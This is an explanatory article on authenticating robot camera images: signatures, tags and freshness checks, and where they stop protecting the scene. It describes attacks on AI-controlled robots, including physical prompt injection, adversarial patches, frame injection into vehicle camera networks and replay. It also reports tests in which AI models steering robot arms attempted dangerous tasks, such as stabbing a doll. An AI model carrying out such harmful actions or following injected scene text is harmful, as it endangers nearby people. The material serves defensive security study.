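# Camera authentication for robots: proving where an image came from and whether it shows the real scene

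## How a camera image reaches a robot's decisions

Camera authentication uses cryptography to establish which device produced an image and whether anyone has altered the image since. News photographers use it to show where a picture came from. A robot uses its camera images to decide its next movement, so an altered image can change what it does. The robot-testing company Robocurve published an experiment on this, called RoboSpoof, in November 2026. According to ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), five AI models steering two real robot arms attempted dangerous tasks in 81 of 300 trials on unaltered video, and in 291 of 300 after the researchers edited the video to make the objects look harmless.

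Cryptography can provide source authentication, proof that data came from the holder of a particular key, such as a known camera. A robot also needs scene correspondence, which means that the image was produced by the scene the robot treats it as showing, at the time the robot assigns to it. A camera that signs every frame while a photograph hangs in front of its lens provides source authentication without scene correspondence.

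### The path of one frame

A robot arm on a workbench might be told to put a cup on a tray. One camera sits on its wrist beside the gripper and moves with it. A second camera hangs overhead and covers the whole bench. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides such a robot into four layers: the physical parts, the system software that connects them, the algorithms that make decisions, and the cloud services behind the robot. A camera frame passes through at least the first three layers.

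**Scene and lens.** Light reflects off a cup on a bench and passes through the camera's lens, which projects the three-dimensional scene onto a flat surface. The projection does not preserve distance, so a small cup nearby and a large cup farther away can produce the same image, as can a good photograph of a cup. Anyone who can put an object in view can therefore change what the camera records, without a password or any contact with the robot's electronics.

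An attacker can mislead a robot by changing what its camera sees. One method is recapture, in which the camera accurately records a screen, print or projection of a scene that is not there. Another is physical prompt injection, in which the attacker places text in the scene that a model reads and follows as an instruction. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) describes such text working against a small robotic car in a university building, in both good and bad lighting. A third method uses an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to mislead a model. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a real robot arm told to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch attack and in 5 of 20 with one. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues,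 2026) points out that attacks through the environment bypass digital defences and can keep working across different models and after software updates.

**Sensor and readout.** A grid of light-sensitive cells sits behind the lens. Each cell collects electric charge during the exposure, and a readout circuit turns the charges into numbers. Many cameras read one row at a time, so the top and bottom of the frame show slightly different moments. In a signal injection attack, an attacker uses light, radio waves or sound from outside the camera to make the sensor or its wiring record something that was not in the scene. *Phantom Menace* (2025) examines laser light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound directed at the cameras and microphones of AI-controlled robots. The attacker needs suitable equipment and a position from which the signal can reach the hardware, but does not need a login.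 The sensor outputs false numbers, which every later stage then processes correctly.

**Image processor.** Each sensor cell measures only one colour, usually through a red, green or blue filter. A processor, often inside the camera, fills in the missing colours, adjusts brightness, suppresses noise and may compress the result. These legitimate steps change pixel values, so a signature over the raw sensor data no longer matches the finished image. The camera maker must choose when the camera signs, which determines how much the signature covers. Capture integrity means that the signed pixels are what the sensor recorded, with nothing replaced before signing.

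The camera's supplier is in the strongest position to tamper with images. Anyone who builds the camera, writes its internal software or swaps it for another unit can alter pixels before the image is signed, and may also hold the signing key. This requires a place in the supply chain, or unsupervised access to the robot with basic tools.

**Cable or network.** The wrist camera in the example sends its frames down a cable inside the arm. The overhead camera uses the workshop network, which it shares with other machines. A device on that network, or one spliced into the cable, may be able to read, drop or replace frames. Feed injection means replacing or altering image data after the sensor has recorded the light, whether in hardware, in software or on the network. Replay means sending a genuine older recording as if it were live.

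Someone can gain access to a robot over a network without being in the same building. *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, a 2018 paper, reports a search of the entire IPv4 address space for machines running the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used robotics platform. The search found a number of robots whose sensors and motors were open to anyone. The investigators read images from one robot and moved it, with the consent of the US university research group that owned it.

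**Driver and message software.** On the robot's computer, a driver, the program that operates the camera, assembles the incoming bytes into a frame and attaches a time. ROS 2, the successor to the system in that scan, is widely used to send frames to the programs that need them. Each program publishes messages under a named topic, such as one for the wrist camera and one for the arm's joint angles, and other programs subscribe to the topics they use. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots in warehouses and agriculture run on ROS 2, as does NASA's VIPER rover. Its security features, called SROS 2, protect messages once they have entered the communication system.

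An attacker who can run software on the robot can act before that point. On a real arm, Shen and colleagues replaced camera frames and joint readings before publication, using code that had only ordinary user rights. Such code might arrive in containers, the ready-made bundles of software that robot developers often download. The team counted 74.7 million downloads of ROS-related containers, of which 10.2% came from outside the main verified publishers. The team does not claim that any of these bundles is malicious, and the figure indicates only how much third-party code runs with the same rights as the robot's own programs.

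Before the frame reaches the model that chooses an action, more software usually shrinks it, often to a few hundred pixels on a side, and converts it into the numerical form the model accepts. If the model runs in a data centre, the frame also crosses a network a second time, with the same exposure as the first time. A check at the camera's port does not cover the resizing or the second network crossing.

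### Hashes, signatures and proofs of freshness

Defences along this path draw on a small set of cryptographic tools.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is a single word or an hour of video. If one pixel of the cup changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. The hash alone isn't evidence of where an image came from, because an attacker who replaces the image can compute a new hash for it.

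A *digital signature* adds the origin. The camera holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and the robot holds the matching public key. For an image *m*, the camera computes

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

and sends *s* along with the image. The robot hashes the image it has received and uses the public key to test whether *s* fits that hash. Anyone with the public key can run the test, while only the holder of the private key can produce an *s* that passes. The protection therefore runs from the point where the camera computes the hash to the point where the robot checks it. It covers nothing that happens to the image earlier or later.

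A *message authentication code*, or MAC, does a similar job with one secret key that the camera and robot share. The camera computes a short tag from the image and the key, and the robot repeats the calculation and compares the tags. MACs generally take much less computing than signatures, which matters when the robot must check thirty frames a second from two cameras. However, any computer that can check a tag can also make one, so an attacker who takes over the program that checks the overhead feed and reads its key can forge that feed.

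The robot still needs a way to verify whose public key it is using. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device, such as the overhead camera with a particular serial number. The signer is an authority that the robot's operator trusts, such as the camera's manufacturer or the operator's own security department. A robot that stores the authority's public key can accept a newly installed camera without anyone loading that camera's key by hand, but it will also accept any other certificate the authority signs, including one signed by mistake.

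None of this stops replay, because yesterday's image of an empty tray still carries a valid signature today. The robot also needs freshness, meaning that an image is recent and not a stored one sent again. There are two common ways to establish freshness.

One way to detect replayed images is a *counter*. The camera numbers its frames and signs each number together with the image, and the robot rejects any frame whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted. This blocks a recording from yesterday. But someone on the network can still hold frames back and release them in the right order half a minute late, and they will all pass the check because a counter shows the order of frames, not their age.

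The other is a random *nonce*, a number that the robot draws at random and uses once. The robot sends the nonce *r* to the camera, which signs it together with the image and the frame number *n*:

*s* = Sign(private key, H(*m*, *n*, *r*))

A stored signature cannot contain the robot's nonce *r* if *r* was generated after the signature was made. If the robot sends *r* and receives the signed answer 50 milliseconds later, the signature is at most 50 milliseconds old. Whether the image is equally recent depends on capture integrity, because a camera with corrupted internal software could attach the new nonce to an old picture.

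### Two kinds of model in control

Two designs are common for the model at the end of the path, and they use the image differently.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. As a planner, it receives the camera frames and the instruction and writes what should happen next, often as a tool call, which is a line of structured text that another program carries out. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes this arrangement in an earlier Robocurve test, where general models received camera images and set arm positions through tool calls. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a median of 15 calls and 154 movement steps over a median of 107 seconds. Dividing these medians gives a rough estimate of one call every seven seconds and ten steps per call. Between calls, the arm moves based on an image that is already several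 seconds old.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into numbers that control the robot's joints or gripper, commonly several times a second. The basic design has no separate step that records what each object is, for example that the white object on the left is a cup.

Many robots use a general model to choose the subtask and a vision-language-action model (VLA) to carry it out, partly because general models have performed poorly at low-level control. In tests by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, general models controlling an arm at a low level completed between 0 and 5.5% of full tasks. Newer models had more success when they could call on ready-trained VLAs.

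A robot's design determines where an error caused by a false image might be caught. A planner produces text that a supervising program can inspect before the arm moves, and the planner itself can refuse an order. In the Robocurve test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 times, always when ordered to stab a baby doll, and each refusal took a single call. As Tom's Hardware notes, that order was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test doesn't show whether the wording or the image prompted the refusals. To the extent that the image did, an attacker who controls the image also controls the refusal. One weakness specific to planners is that words painted on the cup and words typed by the operator enter the same model, which can't reliably tell them apart. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces less that can be inspected, and a patch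 that changes its output directly changes how the arm moves.

### Each action changes the next image

Both designs run in a closed loop. The robot takes an image, acts, takes another image of the changed scene and acts again. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes continuous feedback in its definition of the field. At step *t*, the model π takes the image *x*ₜ and the instruction *g* and chooses the action *a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *g*). The action changes the real scene from *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁, and the cameras capture *s*ₜ₊₁ as the next image, *x*ₜ₊₁.

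When the images are accurate, the robot can correct small errors. If the gripper comes down two centimetres to the left of the cup, the next wrist image shows the gap and the model corrects for it. But if someone alters every frame from both cameras so that the cup appears two centimetres from its true position, the correction steers the gripper to the wrong place. The model keeps computing *a*ₜ from the false image while the real scene responds to the real movement, so the image and the scene can diverge further with every step. Shen and colleagues observed this divergence in full on their arm, where the false data also fed the robot's own control model, which kept planning for a task that the physical arm was no longer doing.

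Smaller errors can grow in the same way. Ma and colleagues argue that robot software rarely passes uncertainty from perception on to planning and control, so a robot often acts on a doubtful image as if it were reliable when it could slow down or look again. Feng and colleagues add that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. For example, a robot arm that misreads an image may knock a cup off the bench before the next frame arrives, whereas someone can delete a chatbot's mistaken description of a picture.

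The loop also makes the attacker's task harder, because the robot takes a new image after each movement and one forged image is seldom enough. Antipov (2026) reports in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* that the models in RoboSpoof received new frames after every action, so the researchers had to keep the deception going from frame to frame. A stored recording will usually fail, because the wrist camera's view has to change exactly as the arm moves and the overhead view has to show the arm in the same pose. An attacker on the robot's own computer has an easier task, because the motor commands pass through the same machine as the images and the attacker can match each false frame to the expected movement.

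## What a camera's proven identity says about its image

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building uses two cameras, one on its front and one that the building's owner has fixed to a corridor wall so that the robot can look for people before it turns the corner. The robot checks the signature on every frame, and none has ever failed. An engineer who calls these images trusted could be making any of at least six claims, and a valid signature supports some of them much better than others.

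### Six claims about an image

1. *Source authentication*: the key of a known camera signed this image.
2. *Integrity since signing*: nobody has changed the image since the camera signed it.
3. *Freshness*: the image is recent and not a stored one sent again.
4. *Capture integrity*: the signed pixels are what the sensor recorded.
5. *Scene correspondence*: the recorded light came from the scene that the robot assumes, at the time it assumes.
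6. *Sufficiency*: if the other five claims hold, the image shows enough for the decision at hand.

A valid signature is good evidence of both an image's source and its integrity since signing, as long as the camera's private key has stayed private. How much the robot learns about the source depends on whose key was used. Apple (2026) built Apple Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro, so that photographers can prove a picture is a real photograph without revealing who took it. Every finished picture carries the same Apple signature, according to *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026), so a viewer learns that a genuine iPhone took it, but not which one. The delivery robot needs to know exactly which camera took a picture, because a picture of an empty corridor on the third floor doesn't show whether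 the corridor on the second floor is clear.

A signature check tests whether an image's bits have changed since signing, not whether the image looks different. C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed history to a picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how saving the picture in another format breaks the link to its signature, even if nobody can see a difference. A robot has the same problem if its own software shrinks each frame before the check, because every genuine frame then fails.

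How recent an image must be depends on what it is used for. Apple places each picture between two signed times. The phone fetches the earlier one every 15 minutes on average and requests the later one after the capture. If the earlier time fails its check, Apple uses 31 March 2026 instead, the earliest date it allows for any such picture, according to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*. That is good enough for a newspaper. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second covers 900 metres in 15 minutes and 20 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so it needs a limit well under a second. Some machines need even shorter limits. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a protective relay in a power grid that works in cycles of 4 milliseconds.

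Capture integrity fails when someone gives the signing program a false picture. *Signing Right Away* (2025) criticizes cameras that sign in software because, if an attacker inserts a fake video stream at the hardware level, the software gives it a valid signature.

Scene correspondence is easy to confuse with capture integrity, and Apple uses the phrase "semantic authenticity" for both. Its list of requirements defines the phrase as faithfully showing what the sensor captured. Its longer explanation sets a more ambitious goal, that the picture should correspond to the scene the photographer actually photographed. The signing hardware that Apple describes protects what the sensor captured, but it doesn't establish whether the sensor was facing the event or a picture of it.

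Whether an image shows enough depends on what the robot is about to do. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes its safety rules from ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work near people. One rule requires a robot holding a dangerous tool to keep more than a critical distance from any person. A sharp, accurate image of a cup may be enough for a robot arm to grasp the cup, but still leave out a person standing beside the bench.

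An image can also show its scene accurately without passing a cryptographic check. A webcam with no key may show the corridor accurately, and so may a frame that somebody brightened after it was signed. A failed check is therefore a reason to distrust an image, but it isn't evidence that the corridor looks different from the image.

### A model of one signed image

A short formula shows where the signature stops. Let the recorded image be

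*y* = *f*(*s*, *a*, *p*)

Here *s* is the scene, and *a* is any light or signal that an attacker adds. The term *p* stands for the camera's state and position: where it hangs, which way it points, its focus and exposure, the dirt on its lens. The function *f* is the physics of lens and sensor, including random noise. The camera then computes a signature, written σ here because *s* now stands for the scene:

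σ = Sign(private key, H(*y*, *t*, *n*))

where *t* is the time and *n* the frame counter. Apple's design has the same shape. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the sensor's signature as one over the raw pixels joined to a digest of time and device records. The phone's security chip adds a second signature, over a hash of the first and some further camera metadata. Everything under both signatures is a number that the device already holds.

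To check a frame, the robot computes

Verify(public key, *y*, *t*, *n*, σ)

and gets a pass or a fail. The terms *s*, *a* and *p* do not appear in the check. Capture integrity means that the pixels reaching the signing circuit equal *f*(*s*, *a*, *p*). For scene correspondence, *s* must be the assumed scene, *a* must be nothing, and *p* must match the robot's records of where the camera hangs and points.

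The model can also define sufficiency. Many scenes could have produced a given image *y* through an undisturbed camera at position *p*, and *S*(*y*) is the set of those scenes. The image is sufficient for a decision if at least one available action is safe in every realistic scene in *S*(*y*). For example, a picture of a closed cardboard box doesn't show what is inside, which matters to a robot about to lift the box but not to one driving around it.

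### The argument and its objections

The argument against reading a scene off a signature has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a signature passes depends only on bits and a key.
2. Different scenes can produce the same bits.
3. An attacker can sometimes choose which of those scenes the camera sees.
4. Therefore a valid signature does not establish the scene.

One response to the claim that only bits matter is to sign what a picture means. In *PROVES* (2021), a phone signs the raw pixels and sends them to a server called an "image notary". The notary checks this signature and returns its own, which covers the device's ID, the date and an encoding of what the image shows. A web browser can later check with the notary whether the meaning of a downloaded copy has changed, so harmless edits are less likely to invalidate the signature. But the notary computes the encoding from the pixels,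 so a picture of a real corridor and a picture of a good photograph of one get the same encoding.

Tamper-proof sensors provide a better objection. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) proposes a signing chip placed directly after the converter that turns the sensor's electrical signal into numbers, with a separate key for each device. Apple's sensor goes further by starting in a special mode that signs the pixels immediately and prevents the sensor's own firmware from modifying them. Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone, Engadget reports, so that a genuine sensor moved into other hardware fails the check. With such a camera, some real light or signal must have produced the signed bits, which is a large gain over a signature added by ordinary software.

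Signing doesn't protect against manipulation that happens before the data are signed, though. If radio interference disturbs the electrical signal before it is converted to numbers, a chip behind the converter signs the disturbed numbers. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (2019) describes how to fool even a perfect signing camera by playing a fake video on a screen and filming the screen, which the paper calls the "analog hole". Apple also uses an AI model that scores whether the raw data look like the output of an Apple sensor. But a photograph of a screen is also the output of an Apple sensor, so that property alone gives no reason to reject it. The model may also look for traces of screens, but according to Gregory, Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether it does. Gregory adds that specialist capture apps have included such a check for some time.

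Two different scenes will practically never produce exactly the same bits. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits, and sensor noise changes some of them from one frame to the next even when nothing moves. The argument still holds with the weaker premise that different scenes can produce images the robot cannot tell apart, because the signature check passes for whichever noisy version the camera recorded.

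Depth cameras make that weaker premise harder to satisfy. An ordinary image shows an object of height *H* at distance *Z* with a height of *F* × *H*/*Z*, where *F* is the focal length, so a small cup nearby can match a large one farther away. A depth camera measures *Z*, which determines *H*, and a printed photograph of a cup shows up as a flat sheet. *S*(*y*) becomes much smaller, but it still contains a painted replica of the cup, the same cup full or empty, and every arrangement of objects hidden behind it. A depth camera that works by sending out light also gives the attacker another signal to imitate, which adds another *a*.

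Adding a second camera shrinks the set of possible scenes again, because the scene must now match both views, and a print that looks right to one camera looks wrong from the side. A second camera helps less when the deception is part of the surroundings both cameras see, such as the painted replica, which looks right from both positions. Depth sensing and a second camera both narrow the possibilities by adding a measurement. Signatures can protect that measurement on its way to the robot, but they don't narrow the possibilities themselves.

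The best argument against assuming that attackers can choose the scene is the effort it takes. Someone in another country can break into a network and alter thousands of frames, but someone staging a scene has to enter the building, carry equipment and avoid being noticed. If the camera moves with the robot, the false view must also change correctly with every movement. Staging a scene in a locked factory cell may be too much trouble for any attacker.

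Staging a scene is much easier elsewhere. The wall camera in the office corridor has the same still view for months, so a printed photograph on a bracket in front of it might be enough, and it would have to work only for the few seconds in which the robot turns the corner. Anyone who walks through the lobby can tape a notice where the delivery robot will pass it. The difficulty of staging depends on doors, guards and the height of the camera. Frames from the locked cell and the lobby pass the same test, so an operator who relies on staging being difficult has to show that it is difficult at that site.

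Even someone who accepts all three premises may object that the conclusion asks too much. No measurement establishes a scene with certainty, and evidence only has to make one scene more likely than another. That is correct, and it helps to work out which comparisons a signature affects. Take two scenes, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that both reach the robot through a genuine, honest camera. For a given image *y*, the signature is equally likely to pass in either case, so by Bayes' rule

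P(*s*₁ | *y*, valid) / P(*s*₂ | *y*, valid) = P(*s*₁ | *y*) / P(*s*₂ | *y*)

A valid signature makes it more likely that a frame came from the camera rather than from a forger on the network, but it doesn't change the odds that the camera was facing a real empty corridor rather than a photograph of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 10,000 frames are false, with 90 injected on the network and 10 showing a staged scene. Checking signatures removes the 90, which lowers the share of false frames from 1% to about 0.1%. A longer key would not remove any of the remaining 10. The improvement may shrink over time, since an attacker who can no longer inject frames can stage scenes instead.

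### What the identity contributes

Stopping attackers on the network matters a great deal because they have the finest control over the image. Huang and colleagues computed small changes to the frames that two models, ACT and Baku, use to choose a robot's actions. On average, the attack caused a safety violation in 52% of trials in the most dangerous class of scenarios, and in 67% and 50% in two milder classes. If the robot checks the signature at the model's input, any such change made after signing fails the check, however small. The attacker must then alter the image before it reaches the signing circuit or use physical objects, which make individual pixels much harder to control.

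Identity also gives the robot information about *p*. An operator normally measures each camera's lens and mounting once and stores the results under that camera's name. If somebody swaps the feeds of the front camera and the wall camera, every pixel may still be accurate, but the robot will calculate all its distances with the wrong geometry. Source authentication detects the swap. It also confirms that two agreeing images come from two devices, not from one feed sent twice.

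After an accident, stored signed frames help investigators narrow down the cause. If the signed frame shows a person and the robot drove on, the fault probably lies in the robot's software or model. If the frame shows an empty corridor but a witness saw a person there, investigators know which camera to remove and examine. This works only if each camera has its own key and the operator has kept the frames.

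A separate key also allows revocation. Apple can revoke one image or all images from one sensor, and it keeps a running score for each sensor, so a series of slightly odd pictures can count against it. A robot's operator could keep a similar record of how often each camera's images conflict with those from other cameras. However, revoking a camera's key protects a robot only from the next frame onwards. It can't undo movements the robot has already made, whereas a newspaper can still withdraw a picture a week later.

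Hatami and colleagues take a compatible view of power grids, vehicles and robots in general. They argue that fake-detection software should not make the final decision in systems where errors can injure people, and that trust should be based on proof of origin combined with checks against physics.

### Hard cases

The table shows whether each of the six claims holds in eight cases. "Breaks" means that the claim is false, whether or not the robot would detect it. Sufficiency is judged as if the other five claims held.

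| Case | Source authentication | Integrity since signing | Freshness | Capture integrity | Scene correspondence | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | holds | holds | breaks | holds | breaks | holds |
| Screen before the lens | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks | holds |
| Genuine camera turned to another corridor | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks | holds |
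| Mirror that looks like open space | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks | holds |
| Accurate image of a sign with false text | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | breaks |
| Dirty lens | holds | holds | holds | holds | may break | breaks |
| Hostile maker whose camera replaces frames | holds | holds | may break | may break | may break | holds |
| Hostile owner of an honest camera | holds | holds | holds | holds | may break | may break |

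An attacker can show a robot old video by replaying stored frames over the network or by playing the video on a screen in front of the camera. The robot can detect the replayed frames with a nonce, because their old signatures don't cover it. When the video plays on a screen, the camera records new frames of old events and signs them with the current time and the robot's latest nonce.

The turned camera's image shows a real, empty corridor, but it is the wrong one, perhaps because a cleaner knocked the bracket. The error is in *p*. A known marker on the wall or a signed reading from a tilt sensor would reveal many such changes, though the tilt sensor would not detect a purely sideways turn.

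Mirrors are a difficult case because better sensors can make the same error as an ordinary camera. Suppose a large flat mirror stands two metres in front of a robot and reflects a wall three metres from the mirror. An ordinary image shows open space with a wall beyond it. A depth camera that times reflected light measures a path of five metres each way and reports a wall five metres ahead. Two cameras side by side compute the same distance from the difference between their views. A robot that relies on these sensors would drive into the mirror, even with no attacker involved.

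A notice reading "Lift out of order" may hang beside a lift that works. Whether scene correspondence fails depends on what the robot takes the image to show. If the robot takes it to show a notice, scene correspondence holds, but the robot lacks evidence about the lift. If it concludes that the image shows a broken lift, scene correspondence also fails. Physical prompt injection also works through an accurate image.

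A smear on the lens that covers the left third of the view hides whatever is there, but the rest of the image remains accurate. The image is not sufficient for a decision that depends on the hidden part, and a robot that treats the blur as bare floor has made an unsafe guess. If the smear looks like an object, the robot also mistakes it for something that was never in the scene.

Ownership matters when a robot uses someone else's cameras, such as those of the office building. *Vronicle* (2021), a system for videos with a verifiable history, assumes that the camera's operator may be malicious. The camera signs each frame and, separately, a record of where the frame came from. The viewer can later confirm which filters a processing service applied. This stops the operator from editing the video undetected, but the operator still decides where the camera points and can leave a parked forklift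 just outside the frame. If the owner also controls the software that sends the data, even the link between sensor and message is open to doubt, as Shen and colleagues showed by attacking their robot arm.

A hostile maker is the hardest case, because the maker creates the hardware that everyone else's checks rely on. One common safeguard is attestation, in which a device's hardware signs a report of exactly which program it is running. Husain and Nguyen tested this safeguard with two server programs that process photographs. Both programs were on the approved list, passed the same checks, and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept data from which the researchers could rebuild a small version of each picture. The experiment concerned privacy and ran on a simplified copy of Apple's arrangement, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. Their reasoning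 also applies to cameras, because attestation identifies which program is running but does not prove how it behaves. An approved camera program that replaced frames only on certain days would still pass attestation on those days. Unlike the secret copying, this would change the output, so an operator could catch it by comparing the images with those from another maker's camera.

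## Signing images between the camera and the robot's software

Some cameras in vehicles and robots send their images with no cryptographic protection. PlaxidityX's *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras* describes a car-security company's test of a rear-view camera that carmakers already use. The testers recorded its video, ordered the camera to stop sending, and played the recording to a computer that stood in for the car's driver-assistance unit. The camera acted on commands from any sender, and the computer accepted any packet that carried the camera's network address. The testers set up that computer themselves, so the result is better evidence about the camera than about the computers in real cars.

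Robots can have the same weakness. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, and found that its programs exchange video, sound and laser scans without encryption. Anyone on the robot's local network can collect this data by listening. The researchers don't report replacing any frames, so they have shown that eavesdropping is possible, but not forgery. A forger could still use the collected data to learn what a genuine feed from that robot looks like.

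### Inserting a stop sign into a car's video

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, altered parts of individual frames. The front camera of their test car, a Kia Niro, sent images to a computer using GigE Vision, a standard for sending camera data over Ethernet. In their scenario, an attacker who has already taken over another device on the car's network wants to stop the car and rob it. The camera and the computer share no key and use no cryptography.

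The camera splits each frame of 1,936 by 1,216 pixels into 263 packets of image data, each holding four or five rows. The packets carry frame and packet numbers, but the standard doesn't require the receiver to check that the numbers rise in order. Peri and Wool built a tool that could inject false data in three ways. For a full-frame injection, it pauses the camera, sends a complete false picture and starts the camera again. For a stripe injection, the camera keeps running and the tool sends false packets for a few rows, timed to arrive before the genuine ones. A patch injection uses the same timing, but the tool copies the rows from the previous genuine frame and adds only a traffic sign, so the rest of the picture looks normal.

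Peri and Wool ran a standard object detector, MobileNetV3, on the altered frames and treated a recognised sign as the point at which a real system would react. No car braked because of a false sign in these experiments. The detector needed 135 false rows, about a tenth of the frame, to recognise a stop sign reliably, and 65 rows for a red light.

They then tested whether software could detect the false data from the video alone. One detector compared the colours of consecutive frames, and another tracked how distinctive points moved between them. They ran both on 10,000 pairs of frames from their own drives and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos. Both detectors were good at catching full-frame injections. The motion detector did very poorly on stripes, because few of the points it tracks lie in the top tenth of the picture. On patches in the public videos, both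 detectors did no better than guessing.

Peri and Wool's own defence asks the camera to change the width of each frame by a few pixels, chosen at random, and checks that the next frame has the requested width. If the attacker sends a full frame of the wrong width, the check fails. A stripe or patch of the wrong width doesn't trigger the alarm, but it comes out slanted and in the wrong colours, and the object detector usually misses the sign. With *b* random bits per frame there are 2*ᵇ* possible widths. The camera sometimes applies a change one frame late, so the check accepts either of the last two requested widths, and the chance of catching one false full frame is

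(1 − 1/2*ᵇ*)²

This gives 25% for one bit and 77% for three. The rates measured in road tests were lower, at 16 to 19% for one bit and 69 to 75% for three.

A single false frame therefore often gets through, but a car must detect a stop sign for at least 2.58 seconds before it comes to a halt, according to Peri and Wool. That is 52 frames at 20 frames a second. With three bits, the longest undetected run of false full frames was four frames. This run lasted 0.8 seconds on the road, where they recorded at 5 frames a second, and they scaled it to 0.2 seconds at 20 frames a second. Both durations are well short of the minimum.

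Peri and Wool acknowledge a weak point in the defence. The width requests travel over the same unprotected network, so an attacker who reads them can keep one version of the sign ready for each width. They describe a cryptographically authenticated channel as more comprehensive but considerably more complex than changing the width.

### A tag and a counter on every frame

Such a channel can use the message authentication codes and counters introduced earlier. The steps for one camera are:

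1. At start-up, the camera and the robot check each other's certificates and agree on a new secret key *k* for this session.
2. For frame number *n*, the camera computes a tag *T* = MAC(*k*, *n*, *m*), where *m* contains the pixels and details such as the frame's width and time. It sends *n*, *m* and *T*.
3. The robot computes the tag again from the *n* and *m* it received, and discards the frame if the result differs from *T*.
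4. The robot discards the frame if *n* is not higher than the number of the last frame it accepted.

Step 3 stops all three of Peri and Wool's injections, whether the attacker changes the whole frame or 65 rows, because the attacker doesn't know *k* and can't compute a tag for a picture with a stop sign in it. A frame replayed from the same session passes step 3, but its old number fails step 4. If the attacker gives it a new number, the tag no longer matches. A recording from yesterday fails step 3 because the session key has changed.

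An attacker on the network who can no longer add a stop sign to the image can still leave the car without a usable picture. If a single false packet arrives before the genuine one, the whole frame fails verification. Giving each packet its own tag reduces this problem, since the receiver can discard the false packet and keep the genuine one. An attacker who can block packets can still cut off the feed.

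Commands to the camera need protection too. The attacks by PlaxidityX and by Peri and Wool both took over the feed by telling the camera to stop sending. Tagging only the images prevents the attacker's recording from being accepted, but the attacker can still switch the camera off or change its exposure so that it puts valid tags on useless, almost black frames.

The tags take up little bandwidth. One frame from Peri and Wool's camera is about 2.35 million bytes. A tag of 16 bytes, a common length, adds less than 0.001% to that. Tagging each of the frame's 265 packets, including the two that mark its beginning and end, adds about 4,200 bytes, or 0.18%.

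Computing the tags takes more work because every byte of the image goes into the calculation. At 20 frames a second, the camera has to process 47 million bytes a second, and it is a small device that must not overheat. PlaxidityX warns that authentication or encryption could drastically slow a camera link, though it gives no measurements.

The delay also depends on how the receiver uses the frames. With one tag per frame, the robot has to wait for the last row before it can trust the first, and a frame of this size takes at least 19 milliseconds to cross a gigabit link. Software that needs the complete frame anyway is delayed only by the tag calculation. Software that starts processing the top rows while the rest is still arriving has to either wait for the whole frame or use tags on smaller pieces.

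### Protection from the sensor chip to the processor chip

Camera makers can use an existing scheme from the MIPI Alliance, the industry group that maintains CSI-2, a very common interface between image sensors and processors. The group has added a set of security specifications to CSI-2. *MIPI Camera Security Framework* describes the protection as running "silicon to silicon", from the sensor chip to the chip that processes the images. Any kind of bridge or cable can connect the two, because these parts only pass the data along and can't produce valid tags. The first release is for wiring inside cars, but the group says the framework may also suit other machines that use CSI-2 sensors.

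The sensor and processor first authenticate each other and set up a session. The sensor then adds tags to the image data. The designer can choose between two sets of algorithms for this. The simpler set, for sensors with little computing power, provides tags without encryption. The other can also encrypt the images but needs dedicated circuits in the sensor. The designer also chooses how often the sensor sends a tag, for example once per message or once per frame.

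According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, the group released a specification for protecting image data in April 2024 and one for protecting commands in December 2025. Equipment that follows only the older specification could still have the open command channel that both car-camera attacks used.

Designers can also protect only part of each frame, which MIPI Alliance's *Automotive Imaging Systems* describes as a way to stay within limits on bandwidth, power and heat. They need to choose that part carefully, because an attack may alter only a small area. Peri and Wool's red light took up 65 of 1,216 rows, or about 5% of the frame. If a designer leaves the top tenth of the picture without tags because it usually shows sky, an attacker has enough room to add a traffic light where a driver would expect one.

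The specifications also include safety features that can be mistaken for security features. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* lists a frame counter that detects lost or repeated frames and a checksum that detects transmission errors. Both guard against accidents, and an attacker who changes a frame can compute a new checksum. The sensor applies security to the image before adding the safety features, so a designer who wants to stop replay should check that the tag covers the counter the receiver relies on. The full specifications are available only to MIPI members, so outsiders can't easily examine these details.

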